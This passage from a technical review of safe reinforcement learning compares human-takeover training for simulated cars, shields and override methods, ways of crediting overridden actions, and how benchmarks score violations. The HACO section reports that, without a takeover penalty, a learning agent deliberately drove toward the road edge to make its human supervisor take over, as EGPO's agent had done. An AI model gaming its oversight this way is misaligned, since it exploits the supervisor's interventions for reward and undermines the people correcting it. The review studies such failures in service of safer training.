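EGPO kept violations close to zero throughout training. That count excludes any crashes the expert had during its own training, which relied on trial and error. The imitator was safer in the test, but it drove at 15 kilometres per hour, while EGPO's agent averaged 27.5. With weaker experts, whose success rates were 60% and 30%, training violations rose and the final agents received less reward.

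Peng and colleagues also offer a proof that the expected discounted number of failures during training is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\Big(1+\frac1\eta+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}K\Big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the expert's highest failure probability per step and $K$ measures how many actions the rule permits. The proof assumes that the task agent's probability for an action never exceeds 1. That is true for a short list of actions such as "left" and "right", but continuous steering has a probability density, which can be much higher than 1. Suppose a very narrow band of steering angles would clip a cone. The expert hardly ever steers within that band, so $\epsilon$ is tiny, but the rule may permit those angles, and a task agent could choose one every time. The bound therefore does not hold for the continuous controls used in the experiments.

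### A human at the wheel

In a small trial on a single map, Peng and colleagues replaced the expert program with a person. The agent reached a 90% success rate after 15,000 steps, with about 6 violations during training. SAC with an adjustable penalty needed 185,000 steps to reach a similar success rate and had about 450 violations.

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, developed this into HACO, which uses neither a reward nor a cost from the simulator. A person watches the car with their hands on a steering wheel and presses a paddle to take over when a dangerous situation is about to occur. The task agent learns to value the person's actions above the ones it proposed at those moments. It also learns to avoid takeovers, through a penalty of

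$$1-\frac{a_n\cdot a_h}{\lVert a_n\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert},$$

where $a_n$ is the agent's action and $a_h$ is the person's. The penalty is zero if both point in the same direction and 2 if they are opposite, and it applies only to the first step of a takeover.

The researchers chose this form because people react late. By the time the person takes over, the agent may already be correcting its mistake, and a fixed penalty would punish the correction. With a fixed penalty of 1, the agent learned to stay where it was and never drive. With no penalty, it drove towards the edge of the road to make the person take over, as EGPO's agent had done.

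The table compares HACO with methods that learned without a person. The violation rates in the fourth column can be calculated from the second and third columns.

| Method | Training steps | Training violations | Violations per 1,000 steps | Test success | Violations per test episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 | 83% | 0.79 |
| SAC with fixed penalty | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 2.8 | 82% | 0.73 |
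| SAC with adjustable penalty | 1,000,000 | 1,840 | 1.8 | 73% | 0.72 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 1,000,000 | 4,360 | 4.4 | 21% | 1.71 |
| PPO with adjustable penalty | 1,000,000 | 11,640 | 11.6 | 51% | 1.18 |

HACO had about one-ninetieth as many violations during training as the most successful alternative, mostly because its training was shorter. Its violation rate per step was about a third of the alternative's. This per-step comparison probably understates the person's effect, because an unsupervised learner is likely to crash most often in its first 30,000 steps. After training, HACO's agent was no safer than the two SAC agents. It drove cautiously and often gave way at junctions, which Li and colleagues attribute to the person's habit of slowing the car down to rescue it.

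The training run took about 50 minutes. The person was in control for 8,316 of the 30,000 steps (28%) and had to watch the rest. When the supervisor intervened less often but for longer each time, the success rate dropped to 40%, although this comparison is based on a single run.

Li and colleagues also tried HACO in CARLA, a more detailed city-driving simulator. After 10 minutes and 8,000 steps of training in one town, the agent reached its destination in 35% of trips in another town. PPO had the same success rate after 500,000 steps, but its test violation score was 81, compared with 12 for HACO.

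### Getting more from each takeover

Recent takeover studies try to reduce the human's work. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) presents PVP, a successor to HACO that the researchers tested with people using a steering wheel, a gamepad and a keyboard. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, go further by using dots on the supervisor's screen to mark the car's predicted path for the next second, or ten steps. The supervisor takes over if the path leads to a crash.

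The PPL method also applies each correction to situations the car has not yet reached. If a person steers left to avoid a cone, the agent learns to prefer that action in the current state and in the next four predicted states. Looking further ahead made the results worse, because the correct action a second later may be different.

In tests with real people in MetaDrive, each method had 10,000 steps.

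| Method | Test success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| PPL | 76% | 29% |
| PVP | 46% | 49% |
| Thrifty-DAgger, which asks for help when uncertain | 45% | 32% |
| HACO | 11% | 63% |

PPL's training took 12 minutes. HACO's 11% success rate is consistent with its earlier 83%, which it reached with three times as many steps. PPL therefore seems to learn much faster at the start, but this result doesn't show how the methods would compare after longer training. The human supervisor's own success rate was 95%.

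The car can also decide when to hand over control. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) tests this on a simple MetaDrive road with two bends, some cones, a roadblock and no other traffic. After 2,000 training steps, the car requested help only near the cones and the roadblock, and after 4,000 steps it no longer needed any. A car that requested help based on its uncertainty kept requesting more than it needed.

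### Shields in traffic

On a motorway, distance and speed alone can reveal many dangers, so a shield based on a simple calculation may be enough. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026) studies an automated car joining a platoon, a group of automated cars driving in convoy. The learned policies had relatively high collision rates in dense traffic until the researchers added a shield that checks the time to collision in front and behind before the car changes lanes or adjusts its speed. The collision rate then fell to almost zero, and the car abandoned the manoeuvre when it would otherwise have collided. The version trained with PPO still joined successfully at least 96.8% of the time in denser traffic.

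Abandoning a lane change does little harm in this task, because the car can stay in its lane. A car that has to leave a motorway at the next exit has less freedom to abandon one.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed rule in CARLA. The gap to the car in front must be large enough to avoid a crash even if that car brakes as hard as it can. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, and the following car takes one second to react. Each car needs 75 metres to stop once it brakes, so the gap must be at least the 30 metres that the following car covers before it reacts. If the car in front is going only 20 metres per second, it can stop in about 33 metres, and the required gap grows to about 72 metres.

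The car can accelerate, slow down, hold its speed or change lanes. If the rule rejects the first choice, a second network trained without that action proposes another. There are 11 networks in total, for different sets of permitted actions. The paper reports substantial gains in safety and efficiency over earlier methods in two-lane traffic. However, its safety check is weaker than a winning region. If the cars in front and behind are both too close and the other lane is also unsafe, the table of safe actions still lists "hold speed", which may be the least dangerous option but cannot guarantee that the car will avoid a crash.

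A real car also receives information late. *Towards Responsible AI* develops shields for delayed observations and tests them in a grid world and in CARLA. Such a shield has to allow for everything that may have happened since the last observation. For example, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second may be 0.75 metres from the observed position if the observation arrives half a second late. According to the thesis, this work is the first to use shields for collision avoidance in realistic driving simulators. The probabilistic method of Ascari and colleagues reduced violations on simple city maps but has not yet been tested in CARLA.

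### What simulated traffic leaves out

Most of these cars had better information than a real car would. Yan and colleagues took the exact position and speed of every nearby vehicle from the simulator. In MetaDrive, the car received 240 distance measurements with a range of 50 metres, and HACO's agent in CARLA received a top-down view with every object labelled by type. SAGE learned from ordinary camera images, but it trained and raced on the same circuit, so the test doesn't show whether its critic would recognise the edge of an unfamiliar road.

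Cai and colleagues tested how prediction errors affect PPL by adding random noise to the predicted path. In MetaDrive, PPL still beat the alternatives when the noise was a quarter as large as the prediction. Random noise is a mild test, though, because a real vision system can also miss a pedestrian completely.

Other drivers are harder to simulate. A real driver may brake when a car cuts in or speed up to close the gap. Yan and colleagues address this by varying the driving styles of surrounding vehicles and adding hostile manoeuvres. In one test, Cai and colleagues instead predicted the car's path as if all other vehicles stood still. With a program acting as the supervisor, the success rate fell only slightly, from 81% to 78%. But a car travelling at 15 metres per second moves 15 metres during the one-second prediction, so the simplification could fail in fast cross-traffic.

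The experiments also often use a program in place of the human supervisor. The program in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) reached its destination in about 80% of episodes and crashed in about 10%, so it was far from an ideal instructor. But it needed no rest, whereas HACO's human supervisors rested for at least three hours after each session of about an hour. Those supervisors were also in no danger, and none of the experiments shows how reliably a person would take over in a real car at speed.

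Rare events remain a problem even in a realistic simulator, because an agent encounters only some of them during training. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in CARLA, finds that most recent methods include no explicit safety mechanism and that existing benchmarks lack low-speed traffic. A takeover rule learned from an expert is also weak on rare events, since the expert may never have seen them either. A distance rule needs no earlier examples, but it protects the car only from the dangers its designer thought to measure.

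## Direct comparisons of ways to override

The driving experiments cannot show which kind of override works best, because each method also had its own task, learning algorithm and test for danger. Krasowski and colleagues held these constant. They gave every safety agent the same set of safe states and varied only how it dealt with unsafe actions.

### Replacement, projection and masking

*Replacement* substitutes a safe action that need not resemble the proposed one, such as a random safe action or the output of a failsafe controller (a kind of backup policy). *Projection* substitutes the safe action closest to the proposed one. Both are forms of post-shielding because they act after the task agent proposes an action. *Masking* is a form of pre-shielding that removes the unsafe actions before the task agent chooses.

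Suppose the parking car's policy accelerates with probability 60%, holds its speed with 30% and brakes with 10%, and only accelerating is unsafe. The table shows how often the car then executes each safe action.

| Override | Hold | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement with a random safe action | 60% | 40% |
| Replacement with a failsafe "brake" | 30% | 70% |
| Projection | 90% | 10% |
| Masking | 75% | 25% |

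Random replacement divides the 60% equally between the safe actions. Projection gives all of it to "hold", the safe action closest to "accelerate". Masking keeps the original three-to-one ratio of holding to braking.

These differences affect exploration. Random replacement makes the car try every safe action more often, while projection makes it mostly try actions at the edge of what is safe. Masking leaves the car's preferences among the safe actions unchanged.

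For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, projection requires solving an optimisation problem at every step, often with a control barrier function as the constraint. Krasowski and colleagues knew of no masking method for continuous actions, so they designed one that shrinks the range of actions to fit the safe range. If steering runs from −1 to 1 and only −0.5 to 0.5 is safe, a choice of 0.8 becomes 0.4. Their method requires both ranges to have the same centre, so if everything from −0.2 to 1 is safe, it can use only −0.2 to 0.2, a third of the safe range.

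### A pendulum and a quadrotor

One task was to balance an inverted pendulum. The other was to keep a quadrotor drone, which moved only in a vertical plane, hovering at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The researchers computed a control invariant set for each task, and the safety agents allowed only actions that were certain to keep the system within it.

Krasowski and colleagues trained each combination with ten random seeds and five learning algorithms. SAC, TD3 and one version of PPO used continuous actions, while a deep Q-network (DQN) and a second version of PPO used a small set of discrete actions.

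None of the safety agents allowed a violation, as the theory predicts. Without a safety agent, three of the five quadrotor learners had violation rates of 94% to 96% in the final tests.

The kind of override made little difference on the pendulum, but on the quadrotor, replacing the task agent's action with a random safe one did best on average. In the final tests, this method averaged −0.18 over the five algorithms, compared with −0.24 for projection (scores closer to zero are better).

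However, the ranking changed with the algorithm. With TD3, masking scored −0.16, replacement −0.19 and projection −0.25. With the continuous version of PPO, replacement by a failsafe controller scored best at −0.27, followed by projection at −0.31, random replacement at −0.39 and masking at −0.43. With the other version of PPO, the failsafe controller scored −0.34 and random replacement −0.13. The choice of replacement action can therefore matter as much as the choice between replacement and projection.

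Krasowski and colleagues attribute projection's weakness to the way it moves an unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe range, where fewer actions are safe on the next step. A few unsafe proposals in a row can leave the agent with almost no safe actions to choose from. Projection also led to more interventions. With SAC, the safety agents changed 52% of the actions in the final tests when they used projection, compared with 5% for random replacement. Small numerical errors sometimes made the optimisation problem unsolvable, so projection needed a fallback. Masking could exclude many safe actions because it used a centred range.

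### What two small tasks can show

The pendulum has two state variables and the quadrotor six. Krasowski and colleagues expect their results to carry over to real systems, because engineers often simplify a complex machine to a small model and treat the rest as a disturbance. This argument is good for the safety guarantee but weaker for the ranking, which depends on how the task agent learns from overrides in the full system. Their way of checking actions also requires too much computation for systems with many more state variables.

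Both tasks reward the agent for staying near a safe point, so safe behavior mostly earns reward too, and a random safe action does little damage. On a racetrack or in a narrow corridor, a random safe action could undo a lot of progress. Projection may not prevent this, since Yu and colleagues found that a small change of action can greatly reduce reward in their racing task.

The earlier comparisons that Krasowski and colleagues review do not settle the ranking either. In energy system control, Ceusters and colleagues (2023) got better results from a failsafe controller than from random safe actions. Brosowsky and colleagues (2021) found that masking learned slightly faster than projection in a driving task. Given this evidence, it seems safest to choose a method on practical grounds. Masking is easy to add when the agent chooses from a short list of actions, and a failsafe controller needs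 only one safe action per state. Projection makes most sense for a designer who already has a control barrier function or a planner that can supply the constraint.

The safety filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* combines two methods. It searches for the nearest action that its critic rates as safe, and switches to a learned backup policy if it finds none.

### Which action the task agent should learn from

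After an override, the task agent can credit the result to the action it proposed or to the action the safety agent executed. It can also credit the proposed action and subtract a penalty.

Suppose a car has one decision left before it reaches a wall. Braking stops it safely with a reward of −1. Accelerating would cause a crash, so the safety agent replaces "accelerate" with "brake". The car's reward estimates for both actions start at zero. It usually proposes the action with the higher estimate but occasionally proposes the other. The table shows where the estimates settle.

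| What the update credits | Estimate for "accelerate" | Estimate for "brake" | Preferred proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | −1 | −1 | Either |
| Executed action | 0 | −1 | Accelerate |
| Proposed action, with a penalty of 2 | −3 | −1 | Brake |

If the car credits the proposed action, it learns that both proposals lead to the same result. This is correct as long as the safety agent stays in place, but the car never learns that accelerating is dangerous.

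If the car credits the executed action, it learns the true value of braking but nothing about accelerating. Every blocked proposal updates the estimate for "brake", so the estimate for "accelerate" stays at its starting value of zero and the car keeps proposing it. If braking earned +1 instead, the car would prefer to brake with the same starting value. Its estimate for the blocked action therefore depends on an arbitrary starting value or, in a neural network, on how the network generalises from other actions.

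The penalty solves this problem by giving the blocked action a low value without requiring a crash. A learner can also make two updates after each override, one for the executed action with its real reward and one for the blocked action with the penalty.

### Conflicting advice on credit

When the safety agent overrides the task agent, Recovery RL attributes the outcome to the action the task agent proposed rather than the executed one. The robot rarely succeeded without this rule. Thananjeyan and colleagues worried that the task agent would otherwise keep proposing the same unsafe actions without learning their consequences. Their safety critic learns from the executed action because it has to estimate what that action does to the robot. The system therefore keeps two records of each override, one with the proposed action for the task agent and one with the executed action for the safety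 agent.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the opposite advice. DESTA likewise bases the task agent's reward on the executed action, although a learner can use that reward and still credit it to the action the task agent proposed.

Part of the disagreement is about what the estimate should describe. Crediting the executed action produces an estimate that describes the environment itself, while crediting the proposed action produces one that describes the environment with the safety agent in it. A task agent that will always work under the same safety agent therefore needs to credit the proposed action.

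Krasowski and colleagues tested these options on the quadrotor. The table shows the final scores, with replacement actions chosen at random. The last row gives the averages of the scores above it.

| Algorithm | Replacement: proposed | Replacement: proposed, with penalty | Replacement: executed | Projection: proposed | Projection: proposed, with penalty | Projection: executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
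| PPO, continuous | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.43 | −0.31 | −0.33 | −0.44 |
| PPO, list of actions | −0.13 | −0.11 | −0.42 | −0.34 | −0.24 | −0.44 |
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.25 | −0.22 | −0.21 |
| DQN | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.09 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| SAC | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Average | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.25 | −0.24 | −0.21 | −0.27 |

Crediting the executed action harmed PPO most. With random replacement, the safety agent still had to change 86% of the actions for one version of PPO and 82% for the other, as expected from the car example. PPO is an *on-policy* algorithm, so it assumes its data come from its current policy. That assumption fails if the policy proposes "brake" 10% of the time but the record shows "brake" at every step. TD3, DQN and SAC are *off-policy* algorithms, which can learn from actions that another policy chose, and the choice of which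 action to credit changed their scores by at most 0.04.

Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend crediting the executed action only when the task agent learns with an off-policy algorithm. However, the task agent in Recovery RL used SAC, which is off-policy, and still failed when it credited the executed action. One possible reason is that a learned recovery policy steers the robot away from danger for several steps, so its actions may be very unlike those the task agent would choose.

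### A penalty for each override

Penalizing the task agent for overrides gave the best average results for both replacement and projection, and it usually reduced the number of overrides. With the continuous version of PPO and random replacement, the penalty cut the share of actions that the safety agent changed from 23% to 10%. A constant penalty was enough, but Krasowski and colleagues warn that it may need careful tuning for other tasks. The robots of Alshiekh and colleagues learned a worse path when penalized for overrides, and HACO's car learned not to drive at all under a constant penalty.

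Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested the penalty on a task where safety and reward conflict. A simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, had to fly a figure of eight, but the permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure, so following the path exactly would have taken it outside that area. The safety agent planned 20 steps ahead and changed each proposed action as little as possible, which is a form of projection.

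The researchers tried every combination of three changes to training: overriding unsafe actions, penalising each override and starting every episode from a state that the safety agent could certify as safe. The penalty grew with the squared size of the correction, which worked better in their tests than the alternatives. A graded penalty helps with projection because all proposals beyond the safe edge lead to the same executed action and reward, so without a penalty the task agent gets no signal about which way to move. A penalty that shrinks as the proposal approaches the safe range gives the agent that signal.

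Combining all three changes gave the highest return and the fewest training violations. Constraints were broken in 0.22% of training steps, compared with 82.8% in ordinary training. The remaining violations occurred because the researchers had softened the constraints so that the planner could always find a solution. The final return, measured with the safety agent in place, was up to 7.3% higher than for an agent trained without one. Much of the benefit was smoother flight. An agent trained without overrides may keep pushing against a limit while the safety agent pushes back, which makes the drone jerk back and forth. The changes reduced a measure of this jerkiness by up to 75%.

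Each training step took five times as long with the planner, although the agents that combined overrides with safe starts needed far fewer steps. In a more detailed simulation that included the drone's internal software, ordinary training steps were only 13% faster. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then flew the trained policies on a real Crazyflie drone, five times each. Training with the safety agent raised the return by up to 20% over ordinary training, but by only 1.5% over training with a well-chosen penalty for violations.

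### Removing the override after training

A task agent that no longer proposes unsafe actions might not need a safety agent. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) train a policy with an override and a penalty, then run it on a humanoid robot without the override.

Their safety agent uses a control barrier function $h$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. Let $v$ be the proposed velocity and $n=\nabla h$ the direction in which $h$ grows fastest. The robot executes

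$$v_{\text{safe}}=v+\max\big(0,\,-\alpha h-n\cdot v\big)\,\frac{n}{\lVert n\rVert^2}.$$

This is a projection, but a single formula gives the answer, so the computer need not solve an optimisation problem at every step. Suppose the robot is 0.5 metres from an obstacle and $\alpha$ is 2 per second. It may approach at no more than 1 metre per second. If the task agent proposes moving towards the obstacle at 1.5 metres per second and sideways at 0.5, the safety agent cuts the approach speed to 1 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

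The task agent also receives the extra reward

$$w\Big[\min\big(n\cdot v+\alpha h,\,0\big)+\exp\Big(-\frac{\lVert v-v_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)-1\Big],$$

which is zero for a safe proposal and negative otherwise. With $\sigma=0.5$, the bracket comes to about −1.13 in the example. In the navigation test, Yang and colleagues set the weight $w$ to 100, so this one proposal would reduce the reward by 113. A collision reduced it by 1, and moving towards the goal at full speed earned 20 per step. The penalty for an override was therefore by far the strongest signal in training.

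In the navigation test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among randomly placed obstacles. The table shows the success rates in 1,000 random test environments.

| Training | With the override in the test | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Override and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Override only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

Once the override was removed, the agent that had trained with the override alone did worse than an agent that had never had one. It had learned to rely on the safety agent, like the car that learns to attribute the results of braking to the actions it had proposed.

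The penalty was mainly what made it possible to remove the override. Penalised agents succeeded in 92.7% of the tests when trained with the override and 91.9% when trained without it, a gap that could be due to chance in 1,000 tests. The override still prevented collisions during training and made learning faster. It also seemed to help under uncertainty. When the researchers added random noise to the robot's motion and tested without an override, the agent trained with both succeeded in 91.7% of the tests, compared with 87.6% for the agent trained with the penalty alone.

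Removing the override still raised failures from 1.0% to 7.3%. Yang and colleagues also prove that their continuous-time formula remains nearly valid in a simulation with small time steps. The proof covers motion under the override, not the policy on its own.

The humanoid was a Unitree G1, trained in simulation with 4,096 copies running in parallel. The safety function was the distance to the nearest obstacle for walking, and the distance between the moving foot and the next stair for climbing. On the real robot, the policy steered around obstacles even when its operator directed it into them. It also climbed stairs without seeing them, including 30-centimetre steps on which a policy trained without the override and penalty stumbled.

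Yang and colleagues had practical reasons to leave out the override. A safety agent on the robot would have to work from noisy estimates of the robot's position, and a humanoid has little computing time to spare. Their robot trials show that the policy can work, but they include no failure rates and no comparison with an override on the robot, so they cannot show what the robot gained or lost without one.

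### Reasons to keep it

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues recommend the opposite based on their own tests, keeping the safety agent after training. Without it, all their policies broke the constraints, even those trained with large penalties, although larger penalties led to fewer violations. Policies trained with the safety agent earned at least as much reward with it as without it, so removing it lost the safety guarantee without increasing reward.

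The two experiments' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, a penalty made the unprotected policy safer but did not eliminate failures. The drone's task was harder because the reward encouraged it to cross the limit all the way around the figure. In a navigation task, a robot only has to get past an obstacle, and it can often do that with plenty of room.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that keeping the override need not limit the task policy's performance. A policy that trains under a safety filter, and keeps the same filter afterwards, can eventually perform as well as the best policy that obeys the safety constraints. This does not contradict the example of the delivery drone, which lost reward because its shield accepted no risk at all, since the proof compares only policies that obey the constraints. The proof does not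 limit how long training takes.

The filter has to stay the same because the task policy adapts to it. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, the policy learns strategies for avoiding unnecessary overrides, which depend on when the filter would override it. *FAITH* (2026) also tests its task policy and filter as a pair, and adds no safety term to the task reward. Its safety critic and filter keep learning from stored data, including old unsafe and nearly unsafe moments, which helps prevent the kind of forgetting Saunders and colleagues saw in Pong. Like DESTA's task agent, the task policy still needs its safety agent after training.

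*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) alternates between training steps that improve a policy's performance and steps that move its actions towards their safe projections. This makes the policy safer without combining safety and performance into one score, as a penalty in the reward would. The method learns from a fixed set of demonstrations, including some for autonomous racing, so the same benefit hasn't yet been shown for an agent that explores by trial and error.

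SAILR's theory allows the safety agent to be removed in principle, but its bound on the remaining risk grows with any shortfall in the task agent's training. Testing can measure that risk directly, though only roughly. If a policy completes 1,000 random test runs without a violation, its true violation rate under the same conditions could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

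## What the benchmarks assume and how their scores differ

The number of violations in a test depends on both the safety agent and how the benchmark counts them. If a car scrapes along a barrier for 50 time steps, one benchmark records a single accident and another adds 50 to the cost. A third sets a limit on total cost, and the car may still be well below it. Benchmarks also differ in what a safety agent can know about the environment before training starts.

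### Five test environments

OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019 to measure how well agents respect safety constraints while they learn. In its 18 constrained tasks, a simulated robot crosses a cluttered floor to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. The robot is a point-shaped vehicle, a car with two driven wheels or a four-legged walker. Depending on the task, it has to avoid danger areas, fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects and buttons other than the current target. The danger areas are circles on the floor that the robot can move through, whereas pillars block its way. By default, the cost is 1 on every time step with a forbidden contact and 0 otherwise.

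Safety Gym leaves the choice of cost limit to the designer. In their own experiments, Ray and colleagues allowed a cost of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. They trained the two simpler robots for 10 million steps, so a training run that meets this limit on average can include 250,000 costly steps.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilds and extends Safety Gym, partly because Safety Gym relied on a software interface that received no updates after 2021. OpenAI has since archived the original code. *Safety-Gymnasium* adds camera-based tasks, multi-agent tasks, and tasks in which running robots incur a cost on every step above a speed limit. In another group of tasks, one robot hand must keep its finger joints within a restricted range while throwing a ball to another. It also supplies 16 learning algorithms, none of which uses a separate safety agent.

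Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *safe-control-gym*, chose three much smaller systems: a cart that balances a pole, a drone that moves only up and down, and a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Each has to hold a position or follow a path. The constraints have the form

$$c^j(x_i,u_i)\le 0\quad\text{for every time step } i,$$

where $x_i$ is the state, $u_i$ is the action and $j$ numbers the constraints. For example, a height limit of 2 metres becomes "height − 2 ≤ 0". The environment provides these formulas and the equations of motion in a form that a program can manipulate, so a designer can use them to build a planner or a control barrier function. Researchers can also change the robot's mass, add noise to its sensors or push it with simulated wind, which lets them test a safety agent whose model is wrong.

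MetaDrive, the driving simulator used in several of the takeover studies, builds roads by joining randomly chosen curves, junctions and roundabouts. In *MetaDrive*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) scattered cones, barriers and broken-down vehicles on these roads for the safety tasks. Each time step of a collision adds a cost of 1, and the car drives on afterwards. The constrained learners they tested had a cost budget of 1 per episode. *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) calls MetaDrive the most popular benchmark in recent work on safe reinforcement learning for driving, and Cai and colleagues still used it in 2025.

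The newest of the five, Minigrid Safe, comes from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. It adds slippery tiles, actions that sometimes repeat and other moving figures to an existing library of grid worlds. A researcher gives each figure a list of tasks, such as walking to a cell or following the agent, and Minigrid Safe writes a model of the environment for the shield program Tempest. The model treats the other figures as opponents that may make any move, even if they walk a fixed patrol. There is no separate cost signal, but in the published tests the agent lost 1 point of reward if it fell into lava or an opponent caught it.

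The table compares the five as their own papers describe them.

| | Safety Gym | Safety-Gymnasium | safe-control-gym | MetaDrive safety tasks | Minigrid Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | Entering a danger area or touching a forbidden object | The same, plus exceeding speed or joint limits | State or action outside its limits | Hitting a vehicle, obstacle, pavement or building | Falling into lava or capture by an opponent |
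| Yes-or-no or graded | Yes-or-no by default | Yes-or-no for speed and joint limits | Formula also gives the margin | Yes-or-no on each step | Yes-or-no |
| Violation ends the episode | No | No | Not in general | No | Not specified |
| Cost budget | 25 per episode in the experiments | 25 per episode in the experiments | None, as limits apply at every step | 1 per episode in the experiments | None, but the user sets the shield's risk threshold |
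| Model or backup controller | Neither | Neither | Equations of motion and several controllers | No model, but driving programs for other traffic | Automatic model, no backup controller |
| Observations | Robot's own motion and distances to each kind of object | The same, or camera images | Full state, with optional noise | Distances, the car's own state and its route | Grid world, with the exact state for the shield |
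| Variation between scenes | New random layout in every episode | Random goals, layouts or starting points, depending on the task | Optional random starts, masses and disturbances | Generated roads, with separate test roads | Fixed maps in the tests, with random slips or an opponent |
| Training violations | Scored as average cost per step | Plotted, but the main tables score finished policies | Time in violation plotted against training data | Plotted, but the main table scores finished policies | Plotted |

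### One driving log under several rules

Suppose a car drives 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. Nothing goes wrong in 980 of them, but in each of the other 20 the car scrapes along a barrier for 50 steps in a row. That makes 1,000 costly steps out of a million.

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost per episode at most 25 | 1 | Passes easily |
| Mean cost per episode at most 1 | 1 | Just passes |
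| At most 0.0005 costly steps per step | 0.001 | Fails, at twice the target |
| Violations in at most 5% of episodes | 2% | Passes |
| Mean cost of the worst 5% of episodes at most 25 | 20 | Passes |
| Mean cost of the worst 2% of episodes at most 25 | 50 | Fails |
| No violations | 20 accidents | Fails 20 times |

Ray and colleagues' experiments use the first rule, MetaDrive uses the second and SEditor uses the third. Under SEditor's combined score, this car would get only half the credit for its reward.

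The result under the third rule changes if each episode ends at the first contact. If every accident begins at step 500, the log has 20 costly steps in about 990,000, a rate of 0.00002. The car now easily meets the target it missed before, although it drove exactly the same way up to each accident.

The rate also depends on the length of training. If the car drives another 9,000 episodes without an accident, its rate over all of training falls from 0.001 to 0.0001. Ray and colleagues admit that a long run can average away early harm, and that a steady cost and one that swings wildly can produce the same rate. They still prefer the rate to a total because it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. They also object to counting only the cost above the budget, since costs within the budget are harmful as well.

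Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, criticise expected cost for treating rare severe events the same as frequent mild ones. They propose a measure based on the largest number of costly steps in a row. In each of the 20 bad episodes, that number is 50. If the car had instead brushed a barrier for one step in each of the 1,000 episodes, its mean cost would still be 1, but its longest run of costly steps would be 1 instead of 50.

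The average of the longest runs over all 1,000 episodes is 1 for both cars, so the worst episodes have to be reported separately. Duration is also only a rough guide to severity. A robot that stands in a danger area for 50 steps may do less damage than one that hits a person at full speed in a single step.

### Which safety agents each rule favours

Minigrid Safe automatically supplies an accurate model, which gives computed shields an advantage. In safe-control-gym, researchers can measure how much a less accurate model helps. Yuan and colleagues gave a planner a model whose parameters they had deliberately overestimated by 150%. Before it had learned anything, the planner performed about as well as PPO and SAC did after roughly 1,000 seconds of simulated experience. Yuan and colleagues attribute the planner's efficiency largely to its prior model.

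The results for safety on the cart and pole were similar. The planner and a learned control barrier function, both using the inaccurate model, reduced violations with far less training data than PPO with a learned safety layer. That layer corrects the task agent's actions without a prior model. After training, all three methods satisfied the constraints about equally well. A benchmark that scores only the finished policy would therefore miss most of the model's benefit.

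Safety Gym is much less suited to computed shields. It supplies no model, its robots move in continuous space and the layout changes in every episode, so a table of safe actions for one layout is useless in the next. A shield would need a rule that works across layouts, such as one based on the distance to the nearest object. Safety Gym is easier for learned critics because each distance sensor responds to only one kind of object, so the critic does not have to tell a vase from the goal in an image.

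Safety agents that make the smallest possible correction can also be sensitive to how the environment represents actions, as Ray and colleagues warn, but few comparisons mention this. Suppose a robot's action consists of a speed and a turning rate, each on a scale from −1 to 1, and the robot proposes full speed straight ahead, or (1, 0). Two actions are safe: stopping, at (0, 0), and slowing to half speed while turning, at (0.5, 0.5). The second is closer, at a distance of 0.71 compared with 1, so the robot slows and turns. If the designer halves the robot's maximum turning rate, the same turn becomes (0.5, 1), at a distance of 1.12, so the robot stops instead, although the physical situation has not changed.

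Scoring against a cost budget favours constrained learning without an override, because a safety agent gets no credit for preventing more violations than the budget requires. Ji and colleagues mark as best the policy with the highest reward among those within the budget. When a simulated four-legged robot had to run under a speed limit, an algorithm called CUP earned a reward of 3,297 at a cost of 23.56 per episode, just inside the budget of 25. PPO with an adjustable penalty earned 3,222 at a cost of 5.43. CUP ranks higher under this rule because its reward was 2% greater, although it broke the speed limit more than four times as often.

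Ray and colleagues defend thresholds by arguing that there is usually a point beyond which reducing the harmful quantity no longer makes a system meaningfully safer. That is reasonable for the temperature of a motor, but harder to accept for collisions with people. Their comparison still gives some credit for being safer than the threshold requires. If two agents both meet the threshold, one ranks higher if it has a lower cost rate over training and at least as much reward. If one of them has fewer violations but also less reward, neither ranks higher.

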